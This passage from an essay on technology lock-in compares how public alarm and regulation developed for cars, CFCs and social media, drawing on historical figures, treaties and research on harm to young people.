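Many historians would call most of this ordinary consumer choice. John Rae wrote of Americans' "love affair" with the car, and Scott Bottles concluded from the history of Los Angeles that the public had decided in favour of driving. There is plenty of evidence for this view. Cars ended the isolation of farm families who lived far from a railway station. In cities, they gave people an alternative to unpopular streetcar companies and replaced horses, which left manure and carcasses. In a 1956 Gallup poll, 76% of Americans wanted more express highways between large cities, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. Cincinnati's voters also sided with the motorists when they had a direct vote at the height of the anger.

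Clay McShane replies that an elite of planners and car interests rebuilt the cities. Once the streetcars had gone, residents had to ride buses or buy cars, so their later purchases are weak evidence of what they would have chosen earlier. Norton adds that motorists were a minority in cities when they won priority on the streets. In his view, neither a democratic majority nor a free market produced the change.

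Norton goes a little too far, because Cincinnati held a free vote and the result was not close. But the two sides are partly answering different questions. The benefits of cars explain why millions of people bought them, but not why a child in the road became the one at fault or why cities gave so much land to parking. A person can want a car and also want other people to drive slowly past the house. Voters in Cincinnati could only accept or reject one rather clumsy device, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought about milder limits.

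### The alarm over people inside cars

By the 1960s most Americans relied on cars, and a second alarm concerned the safety of the people riding in them. Safety campaigns had taught for forty years that careless drivers and pedestrians caused accidents. Their slogan was "the three E's" (enforcement, education and engineering), and engineering usually meant road design. Carmakers kept crash data to themselves and argued that a safe car was impossible, according to 99% Invisible's *The Nut Behind the Wheel*. In 1961 General Motors president John Gordon dismissed people who wanted federal rules on car design as "self-styled experts".

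One of them was Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who had published the article "The Safe Car You Can't Buy" in 1959. Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on traffic safety in March 1965, and Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out that November. Its first chapter described how the Chevrolet Corvair could go out of control and roll over. General Motors hired private detectives to look into Nader's life. They found nothing to use against him, and in March 1966 the company's president, James Roche, apologised at a televised Senate hearing. The publicity made the book a bestseller.

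Congress then acted within months. The Senate passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act by 76 votes to 0, and President Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966 with a companion law on state safety programmes. Federal safety standards had covered ships since before the Civil War and aircraft since 1926, but *The U.S. Government's Automotive Safety Program* (Rothberg, 1976) describes cars as essentially unregulated until this act.

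Driving had become safer per mile, with deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles falling from 12 in 1941 to 5.7 in 1964. The rate had begun to creep up again after 1962, however, and people drove so much more that yearly deaths reached about 48,000. Judged by the rate, the alarm came after the worst was over, as Downs would have expected.

Nader blamed the long delay partly on safety organisations that the car industry helped pay for. The National Safety Council answered that carmakers employed only 13 of its 201 board members, and that industry money covered about 14% of its spending on traffic accidents. Those figures weaken the charge that the industry controlled the council, but they matter less if the industry had already shaped everyone's assumptions in the 1920s, because even an independent council could then have kept telling people to be careful.

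### From law to demand

*Societal problems and industry reorientation* (Geels and Penna, 2015) applies a five-phase model to American car safety from 1900 to 1995, combining time series with a detailed history, as in the climate study. Carmakers long denied that a car's design affected deaths, and reluctantly gave way in the mid-1960s under pressure from the public and policymakers. They thoroughly changed their technology, beliefs and mission only in the late 1980s, when buyers had begun to want safety. In the model's terms, about twenty years passed between substantive policy and reorientation.

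Pressure over car safety could also weaken, as it did over climate change. Seat belts are an example. In 1966, only 32% of Americans with belts in their cars said they always wore them. From August 1973, a federal standard required a device that stopped a car from starting until the belts were fastened. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 to make it optional. Building the device was much easier than changing drivers' habits. By 1999, 61% of people who had recently bought or leased a car called safety features the most important factor in their choice.

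The findings come from one industry in one country, and the researchers adjusted the model to fit the case. Still, the law came about two decades before market demand, so carmakers who said in the 1950s that buyers didn't care about safety may have been right about buyers at the time.

### Smog before anyone blamed cars

Los Angeles became alarmed about smog before anyone knew that cars were causing it, a reversal of the usual order, in which the warning comes before the public alarm. On 8 September 1943, smog dimmed the sunlight and angry residents petitioned elected officials, according to The Pop History Dig. In 1947 the county set up the country's first air pollution control district. Haagen-Smit linked the smog to car exhaust only in the 1950s, and before then the protests put no pressure on carmakers.

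California's smog rules later became the model for national ones, including the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 (Equitable Growth, 2016). But carmakers' opposition helped delay the federal deadlines of 1975 and 1976 until 1980 and 1981. Penna and Geels (2012), in *Multi-dimensional struggles in the greening of industry*, found that the history of smog from 1943 to 1985 matched the first three phases of their model well and the last two badly. Public pressure fell, other issues competed for attention, the industry resisted strongly, and few buyers came to demand cleaner cars. Safety was different, plausibly because an airbag protects the buyer's own family, while cleaner exhaust mostly helps strangers.

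### Four alarms and one date of lock-in

The last alarm, about dependence on the car itself, arose sometime between 1959 and 1973. In 1959 San Francisco's supervisors rejected most of the freeways planned for their city, and protests against urban highways spread during the 1960s. The oil embargo of 1973 then showed the whole country how much it relied on driving.

| Harm | Public alarm | Alarm lag (lock-in 1945–1956) |
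|---|---|---|
| Deaths of pedestrians | 1920–1923 | −36 to −22 years |
| Smog in Los Angeles | 1943 | −13 to −2 years |
| Deaths of people in cars | 1965–1966 | +9 to +21 years |
| Dependence on the car | 1959–1973 | +3 to +28 years |

The earliest alarm came at least 22 years before lock-in but failed to keep cars slow. The alarm over occupants came after lock-in, yet it produced a strong law within a year of Nader's book. The remedies explain the difference. Carmakers could add belts, padding and better brakes without anyone giving up driving, and because they brought out new models every year, they could still change the car's design after lock-in. The same was true of the catalytic converter. Slower streets and less dependence on cars would have taken something away from drivers, and later from anyone who needed a car to reach home or work.

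### Charging drivers to enter the city

A congestion charge makes drivers pay to enter a crowded area, so those with the least need to drive there travel another way or stay at home. Because it deliberately takes free access away from drivers, it is a fair test of how firmly the car is locked in.

On 5 January 2025, New York began charging most car drivers $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at busy times. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the charge and uses the money for public transport, counted about 11% fewer vehicles entering the zone than it would have expected without the charge. The authority has an interest in good results, but the drop is large for a modest fee.

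Politics was a much bigger obstacle than the cost of the cameras. The state legislature approved a charge in 2019, but Governor Kathy Hochul halted the planned $15 version in June 2024, a few weeks before it was due to start. She brought it back at $9 after that year's elections. Within seven weeks of the launch, the federal government tried to withdraw its approval, and the authority sued to keep the charge.

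Stockholm tried a congestion charge for seven months in 2006, and traffic into and out of the inner city fell by about a fifth. Much of that traffic came back when the trial ended in July, so the fall was probably not a coincidence. Residents had been mostly hostile beforehand, but unlike Cincinnati's voters, they saw the restriction working before they voted. That September, a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, and it became permanent in August 2007.

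Both cities could do this because they still had dense centres and good public transport. Most people entering Manhattan's business district already came by subway, train or bus, so drivers could switch to these, although about nine out of ten vehicles still kept coming. In a suburb with no railway and an hourly bus, the same charge would mostly collect money from people with no other way to get to work.

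## CFCs: alarm raised by a prediction, and the part played by substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, alarmed the public in 1974 over damage that nobody had yet observed. Two chemists had predicted the damage from laboratory measurements, whereas the harm from cars was visible on any busy street. By 1974 cooling depended much more heavily on CFCs than sprays did, so the same danger was much harder to deal with in cooling.

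### From refrigerators to hairspray

Thomas Midgley, who had led the search for tetraethyl lead, developed CFCs as refrigerants with colleagues at General Motors in 1928. Refrigerators of the time used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and a leak could kill. CFCs don't burn and are hardly poisonous, as Midgley showed fellow chemists in 1930 by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it. General Motors and DuPont set up a company to make CFCs, and CFC-12, the main refrigerant, was on sale by 1931.

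American troops carried CFC insecticide sprays in the Second World War. After the war, manufacturers put the gases into hairspray and deodorant, and makers of air conditioners, insulating foam and electronics also came to rely on them. World production of the two main kinds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, was about 800,000 tonnes in 1974, according to industry figures. More than half of that went into spray cans.

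### How chemists could predict the damage

CFCs react with almost nothing, which makes them safe indoors but also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. The British scientist James Lovelock found CFC-11 in the air all the way to Antarctica, and in 1973 he reported that such gases posed "no conceivable hazard".

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases would end up. They published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974:

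1. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere over several years.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The product meets a loose oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine comes out of the reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a thinner ozone layer lets more of it through.

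Molina and Rowland could also estimate how much gas would build up. If emissions stay constant, the amount in the air rises until as much breaks down each year as factories release:

**eventual amount = yearly emissions × average lifetime**

In 1974, Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. If 800,000 tonnes were released every year, 32 to 120 million tonnes would eventually build up. They expected concentrations to reach 10 to 30 times the level of the early 1970s, so most of the damage was still to come. CFCs would also clear slowly after emissions stopped. CFC-12 lasts about 100 years on average, so roughly 61% of it (e^(−50/100)) would remain fifty years after the last release.

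Chemists could predict ozone loss before anyone observed it, because they could measure the reactions in a laboratory and the companies knew how much gas they had sold. But when CFCs went on sale, nobody had linked chlorine to the loss of atmospheric ozone, so the 43 years before the first warning were mostly years of real ignorance, unlike the decades of leaded gasoline.

### Why sprays were easy to change

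The prediction reached the front page of the *New York Times* in September 1974, and a House subcommittee held hearings in December. Public alarm therefore dates from 1974–1975. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. A recession probably explains some of the drop, but companies clearly noticed the public mood. In June 1975 S.C. Johnson, a large maker of household sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs.

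People could give up CFC sprays because alternatives were already in the shops. They could buy roll-on deodorants and pump sprays, and some cans contained hydrocarbons such as butane, which cost less than CFCs but are flammable. Oregon passed a ban in 1975. In March 1978 federal agencies banned nearly all CFC sprays from that December, with exceptions for a few uses such as medical inhalers. Many manufacturers had switched by then.

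CFCs were much harder to replace in cooling equipment. A refrigerator's compressor, seals and lubricating oil all have to suit the gas inside it. A new refrigerant had to boil at the right temperature, last for years in a sealed system, and ideally be neither toxic nor flammable. DuPont knew of candidates, including HFC-134a, but had no cheap way to make HFC-134a and had not finished testing its toxicity. In the 1980s the industry valued the American equipment that depended on CFCs at about $135 billion.

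### Seven slow years

Many Americans thought the aerosol ban had solved the problem. They lost interest, much as Downs expected, but they did so after an easy success and not because they had learned what a full solution would cost. In 1980 the EPA proposed to limit the remaining uses of CFCs. The Reagan administration, which took office the next year, let the proposal lapse.

The science also seemed to become less worrying. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the world would eventually lose about 16% of its ozone if CFC emissions continued. It lowered that estimate to 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. Chemists were revising the measured speeds of many reactions, and each revision could change the estimate substantially. A regulator who had waited for the estimate to settle would still have been waiting in 1984, with less reason to act than in 1979.

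DuPont stopped most of its work on substitutes around 1980, since nobody would pay more for a new refrigerant while the old one was legal. The European Community agreed to cut CFCs in sprays by 30% and to freeze production capacity, but its factories had so much spare capacity that output could still grow. World production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell to about 600,000 tonnes in 1982, then rose back to about 800,000 tonnes by 1987 as the economy recovered and other uses expanded. By then, factories were also making roughly 200,000 tonnes of CFC-113, mainly to clean electronics.

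In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, in which they promised research and cooperation but set no limits. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted to extend their own bans on CFC sprays to the whole world, and the EC had wanted to do the same with its cap on production capacity.

### The ozone hole and the treaty

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica. October ozone there had fallen by about a third, from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. A hundred units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure, according to NOAA (2026), the US government's atmospheric agency.

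No model had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. Molina and Rowland were right about chlorine, but the models left out reactions on the surface of cloud particles. These clouds form in the very cold air that winds trap over Antarctica each winter, and they help chlorine destroy ozone quickly when sunlight returns. The Academy's reassuring 1984 estimate was therefore already wrong about Antarctica when it came out.

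On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the EC signed the Montreal Protocol. It required them to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and halve it by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 governments agreed to phase CFCs out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. Developing countries had until 2010.

Percival (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Precautionary Principle?*, calls the protocol the most prominent of the rare cases in which governments strictly regulated a risk that was still "entirely theoretical". Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, supports him in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), writing that delegates set the ozone hole aside because scientists could not yet explain it. Research flights that tied the hole to chlorine produced their first results two weeks after the signing. "Entirely" still seems a little strong, because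 the ozone loss had been observed even though its cause was unproven, and it's hard to believe that delegates gave it no thought.

### Why governments agreed

The CFC treaty came thirteen years after the first warning, a short lag compared with those for asbestos and lead. The usual explanation is that substitutes were available, which is true for sprays but only partly true for cooling, because nobody could buy a full range of replacements in 1987. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if regulation guaranteed a market, and it restarted the research it had dropped. The prospect of regulation therefore helped to produce the substitutes that made regulation bearable. The availability of substitutes also doesn't explain which countries led. Western Europe resisted although it could still have made large, cheap cuts in sprays, while the United States had already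 made those cuts and pushed for deeper ones.

The small number of producers made CFCs easier to control. Five companies made all of America's CFCs, and DuPont made about half of those and a quarter of the world's. Officials could measure the gas as it left the factories without inspecting millions of refrigerators. But a concentrated industry can also organise to protect its product, as the Ethyl Corporation did for decades.

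DuPont's interests are the most disputed explanation. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it stood to sell more expensive replacements. In September 1986 an American industry alliance that included DuPont began to support international limits. US producers already faced possible limits at home, because the Clean Air Act had covered threats to the stratosphere since 1977 and an environmental group had sued the EPA to make it act. A treaty would bind their foreign rivals too. However, DuPont didn't campaign for a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than two weeks later a scientific panel reported that ozone had declined over the Northern Hemisphere as well, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. This timing makes it more likely that DuPont adapted to a rule it expected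 than that it planned the rule to sell a new product.

The US government also had an unusually favourable cost-benefit estimate. Sunstein reproduces figures that estimate the treaty's benefits to the United States at $3,575 billion and its costs at $21 billion. Acting alone would still have brought the country an estimated $1,373 billion in benefits. Most of the benefit came from avoided skin cancer deaths, many of them far in the future, so the total depends heavily on how one values those lives. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the benefits would still exceed the costs. The EPA finished its analysis only after the signing, though White House economists had reached a similar conclusion during the talks.

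Fear of skin cancer influenced the politics of CFC controls. In May 1987 newspapers reported that US Interior Secretary Donald Hodel favoured hats and sunglasses over a treaty. Hodel disputed the account, but the ridicule weakened opponents of strong controls. Yet for years most European governments did much less, although Europeans also get skin cancer. Fear probably changed policy only where there was also a campaign, a court case or an existing law.

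The treaty's design explains more of what happened after 1987 than its signing does. Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Members could also speed up existing cuts without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty each time. Developing countries received a ten-year delay and, from 1990, money from a Multilateral Fund. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. Every country has now ratified the protocol, which would have been unlikely without these terms.

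The evidence suggests that substitutes determined how soon each use of CFCs could end, but that American law and the companies' response to it had more influence than substitutes on when governments acted.

### Different lags for sprays and cooling

Lock-in for cooling came gradually, and 1950 to 1970 is a reasonable range for it. By 1950 about 80% of American households had a mechanical refrigerator, and CFC-12 had largely displaced the older gases in new ones. By 1970 about half of new American cars had air conditioning, which also used CFC-12. Sprays never reached lock-in, because rival products stayed on sale throughout and cost no more. Their lag therefore has only an upper limit. If lock-in had not happened by 1978, the lag was below 1975 − 1978 = −3 years.

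| | Sprays (US) | Cooling (US) |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1974 | 1974 |
| Public alarm | 1974–1975 | 1974–1975 |
| Lock-in | Not by 1978 | 1950–1970 |
| Alarm lag | Below −3 years | +4 to +25 years |
| First binding rule | 1978 | 1989 |

For cooling, the evidence delay was 43 years, the alarm delay was at most a year, and lock-in took 19 to 39 years from launch. The lag was therefore between +4 years (43 + 0 − 39) and +25 years (43 + 1 − 19).

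Binding rules followed the alarm by three or four years for sprays and by 14 or 15 for cooling. This comparison is better than most in the history of technology because the gases, the harm and the country were the same. *Social Control of Technological Risks* expects long delays when scientists discover a new mechanism of harm in something already in wide use. CFCs fit that description, yet the delay was long only where they were hard to replace. Sprays and cooling also differed in other ways. Hairspray looked like a luxury and shoppers could boycott it, while hardly anyone would have thrown out a working refrigerator. People in the 1970s also feared mainly the sprays, so a separate date of alarm for cooling might be as late as 1985–1988, which would put the lag between lock-in and alarm at +15 to +38 years.

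Sprays stayed easy to change, as the British case shows. Manufacturers there kept using CFCs in sprays through most of the 1980s, then largely switched to substitutes within about two years when a consumer campaign began in 1988.

### A slow recovery

The world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count, but the ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last so long. WMO, the UN's weather agency, reports from the 2022 scientific assessment that ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

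The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, and its greatest ozone loss was more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, and one of the scientists involved estimates that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

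Some CFCs still escape from old building insulation and landfills, as Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) notes. Factories, mainly in north-eastern China, also released new CFC-11 despite the ban, but Axios' *UN report* (2023) says these emissions have fallen sharply since 2018.

A legal exemption may cause more trouble. The protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because governments assumed that this use would decline and that only 0.5% would leak. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% leaks. At current rates, the leaks could delay recovery in the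 middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. That implies recovery in 2066 without the leaks, much later than WMO's 2040, so the study evidently measures recovery differently, and the length of the delay is more useful than the date.

The late warning also harmed people's health. In 2001 the European Environment Agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the next fifty years. The harm avoided is far greater. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from an institute that campaigns for the treaty, puts the number of cases avoided at hundreds of millions. Any such estimate depends on how fast CFC use would have grown without the treaty.

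### The gases that replaced CFCs

Many refrigerators and air conditioners came to use hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. A tonne of HFC-134a warms the climate about as much as 1,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century. CFC-12 is several times worse, so the switch still helped the climate. But the world was buying far more cooling equipment. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that HFC use was growing by 10 to 15% a year in 2016, fast enough to double in five to seven years. Without new limits, yearly emissions would have risen from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

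HFCs never frightened the public as spray cans had, but governments still agreed to limit them by amending the Montreal Protocol in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. The amendment requires cuts of 80 to 85% from baselines set for each group of countries, by 2036 in developed countries and by 2045 or 2047 in developing ones. Negotiators needed seven years to agree on it, even though they already had a treaty, a fund and a body of experts set up in response to the earlier alarm. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

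Official figures may leave out some emissions. Instruments detect more HFC-23, one of the most potent of these gases, than countries' reports account for, and in November 2026 members of the treaty asked scientists to investigate further. Some uses are also proving harder to change than others, as happened with CFCs. Inhalers need a new propellant that is safe to breathe, and aircraft makers still lack a fully workable replacement for some of their fire extinguishers.

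## Social media: fast adoption, network effects and disputed harm

After twenty years, researchers still disagree about how much harm social media do to young people. Nobody can test the effects of growing up with Instagram the way chemists could test in a laboratory whether chlorine destroys ozone. Governments and courts have begun to act despite the disagreement. Most people now use these services, including many who say they would prefer a world without them.

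### From one university to most adults

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006. According to Pew Research Center, 5% of American adults used social media in 2005, half did by 2011, and 72% did in both 2019 and 2021. Its 2025 figures were 84% for YouTube, 71% for Facebook and 50% for Instagram. Teenagers were well ahead of adults. Among Americans aged 12 to 17 who went online, 55% used social networks in 2006 and 81% did by 2012.

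If adoption levels off at 72% of adults, the logistic formula gives a growth rate of about k = 0.57 a year. On that curve, adoption rose from 10% to 90% of its final level in less than eight years, roughly from late 2005 to mid-2013, and passed the halfway point in 2009.

Users have abandoned individual платforms much more easily than social media as a whole. News Corp bought Myspace for $580 million in 2005 and sold it for about $35 million in 2011. The share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2024, but by then most teenagers were on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram or Snapchat. It therefore makes more sense to date lock-in for the whole group of services than for any one of them, and 2009 to 2012 is a reasonable range. It starts at the halfway point of adult adoption and ends in the year Facebook reached a billion users.

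### Predators, privacy, elections and mental health

Politicians were worried about children on social media before most adults had an account. The earliest alarm was about sexual predators on Myspace. In July 2006 the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 to require schools and libraries that took federal money to restrict access to social networks, but the bill died in the Senate. In January 2008 Myspace agreed on safety measures with 49 state attorneys general.

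Privacy was the next concern. In *Information Revelation and Privacy in Online Social Networks*, Gross and Acquisti (2005) examined the Facebook profiles of more than 4,000 students at Carnegie Mellon University. The students revealed enough personal information to help an identity thief, and hardly any had changed the default privacy settings. In September 2006, hundreds of thousands of users joined a protest against Facebook's new News Feed, which showed people what their friends were doing. By July 2010, Congress was holding hearings on online privacy.

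Public alarm about privacy returned, much stronger than before, in March 2018, after the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica was found to have obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Later that year, Pew found that 26% of American adults who used Facebook had deleted the app from their phones in the past year. But 68% of American adults used Facebook just before the scandal and 69% did a year later, so most of those who deleted the app can't have stopped using Facebook for long.

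Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, warned in 2014 that Facebook could swing an election by choosing whom to remind to vote. Public alarm about elections began after Donald Trump's victory in November 2016, with reports of invented news stories and Russian propaganda. In the autumn of 2017 Facebook told Congress that as many as 126 million people might have seen Russian posts. But *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and found no detectable effect on attitudes or voting. The study covered only Twitter, so Facebook may have been different.

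Public alarm about social media's effect on mental health dates from 2017–2021, although the American Academy of Pediatrics had described "Facebook depression" among teenagers in 2011. The psychologist Jean Twenge reached a mass audience in 2017 with an article in *The Atlantic* asking whether smartphones had destroyed a generation. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's internal research on teenage girls and testified to the Senate. Nearly every state attorney general joined an investigation that began the same year, according to the Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General Jay Jones Announces a $17 Billion Landmark Settlement with Meta*.

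Alarm about social media has continued to grow, at least among teenagers. In 2022, 32% of them told Pew that social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age. In 2024 the figure was 48%, though only 14% said the same about themselves. Embarrassment may explain some of that gap, but teenagers may also have picked up the worry from the news.

### Why people stay on a service they wish did not exist

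Each new user of a social media platform can make life worse for people who have not joined, who then miss the jokes, plans and gossip. This may help explain why people use a platform they dislike, which network effects alone can't explain.

Suppose a student rates life on a campus without Instagram at 10. Once everybody else is on it, the student rates life with an account at 6 and life without one at 3, and so joins. Every other student reasons the same way, so they all end up at 6, when they would all be at 10 if nobody had joined.

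To test this, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2025). The students knew that the researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to people whose answers implied they would accept it. Students had a reason to answer honestly because naming too high a price could make them lose a payment they would have accepted.

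The researchers then changed what the other students would do. In one version, they would ask everyone taking part at the university to deactivate, and presumably some would. In another, everyone taking part would deactivate together. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later policy brief by the same economists, gives the average values for current users:

| Value of keeping access for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
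|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Leaving when others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative values mean that the average user would pay to have the service switched off for the whole group. Students who did not use the apps wanted them gone even more, and including these students brought the averages to −$43 and −$9. By comparison, only 5% of students wanted a world without a maps app, which has no social side. Among users who wanted a service gone but stayed on it, the most common main reason was fear of missing out (76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok).

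These are unusually direct measurements of reversal cost. A student would need to be paid about $50 to leave alone for a month, but students would gain on average if the whole campus left together. This means much of the lock-in comes from the difficulty of leaving at the same time. Liebowitz and Margolis expected entrepreneurs to make money by moving people off a bad standard, but it is hard to see how a company could profit from people simply not using Instagram.

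The result is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on it, so the average depends on how strongly that minority felt. The TikTok answers are not fully consistent. While 60% of its users put a negative value on it, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. A month's break with classmates may appeal to people who would not want TikTok to disappear permanently. College students are heavy users with dense circles of friends, so the trap may be weaker for a 50-year-old who mostly watches repair videos on YouTube.

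### What the studies of harm found

The best evidence that social media harms mental health comes from Facebook's first years, when it opened to one college after another. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin matched the opening dates at 775 colleges with a national survey of students' health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just gained access to Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that didn't have it yet.

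Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived, about enough to move a student from the middle of the group to having worse mental health than 53% of it. The researchers estimate that this is 22% of the effect of losing a job. They think the decline came from students comparing themselves with others, since the effect was larger among those likely to compare unfavorably.

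The method works only if mental health at the early and late colleges would otherwise have changed in parallel. Selective colleges got Facebook first, which might have undermined the comparison, but the researchers found no sign that mental health in the two groups was already diverging. A bigger limitation is that the Facebook of 2004 was a website for college students, with no smartphone app and at first no feed.

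Deactivation experiments test newer versions of social media. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users about $100 to stay off it for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. These users gained about an hour a day, knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported slightly better well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. In a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, Allcott and another team found smaller improvements in people's emotional state after six weeks, of 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

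The people who deactivated knew they had done so, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. But they also left while their friends stayed. If fear of missing out is as important as Bursztyn and colleagues suggest, feeling left out would have offset some of the benefit of quitting, and the experiments would underestimate the benefit of leaving together.

Studies of teenagers rely mostly on correlations. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) used three large surveys covering more than 355,000 adolescents. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways and get very different results depending on which they choose. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran the whole range of analyses and took the typical result. Digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being,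 an association similar in size to that of eating potatoes.

The share of variation is the square of the correlation, so 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020) replied in *Underestimating Digital Media Harm* that the analysis had combined social media with television and other screen use, and girls with boys. Haidt, a social psychologist, puts the correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls at roughly 0.15 to 0.20, or about 2 to 4% of the variation. This is still small, but so are most correlations between a single habit and mental health. A correlation alone cannot show whether social media use makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more.

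### Haidt, his critics and the older panics

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argued that smartphones and social media had "rewired" childhood between 2010 and 2015 and caused a wave of anxiety and depression. He pointed out that rates rose at about the same time in several countries, most sharply among girls.

The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found no effects, small effects or mixed results. She suggested other causes of distress among young Americans, including economic hardship, the opioid epidemic and gun violence. Haidt answered that these could hardly explain similar changes in other English-speaking countries. Some of the American increase in distress may not be real. In *To What Extent Are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes in Reporting?*, Corredor-Waldron and Currie (2024) found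 that new screening advice and hospital coding rules explained much of the rise in suicide-related hospital visits in New Jersey.

Haidt argues that studies of individuals miss harm to the group. If a whole class moves its social life online, a girl who stays off is lonely too, so comparing her with her classmates shows little difference. The college study avoids this problem because Facebook reached a whole campus at once, and it did find harm. But the effect was about as big as in the deactivation experiments, which suggests that individual studies don't miss most of the damage. The National Academies of Sciences concluded in December 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. On the published evidence, a small average harm seems likely, with a larger one for some girls. The claim that social media caused most of the rise in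 teenage depression goes well beyond the data.

Amy Orben doubts that the public's worry is a useful guide. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), she cites a 1941 study that found that more than half of the children examined were severely "addicted" to radio and film crime dramas. Similar worries followed about comics, television and video games. In her account, parents and journalists become alarmed about a new medium, and politicians ask scientists for an answer. The scientists start almost from scratch instead of building on research into the previous medium. Before they have an answer, people start worrying about a newer technology, and the cycle repeats.

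This fits the dates fairly well. The best study of Facebook on campuses appeared about sixteen years after the events it covers, when students had largely moved to other apps. If adults worry about every new medium that children like, their alarm is weak evidence of harm, though it isn't evidence of safety either. Only studies of the services themselves, not Orben's history, can show whether social media are like radio serials in this respect or an exception.

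### Australia's age limit

In 2024, Australia's parliament passed the first national law requiring large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Since 10 December 2025 it has applied to ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. The law allows fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies but none for children or parents. In a sense, it attempts across a whole country the collective withdrawal from social media that Bursztyn and colleagues offered on a campus.

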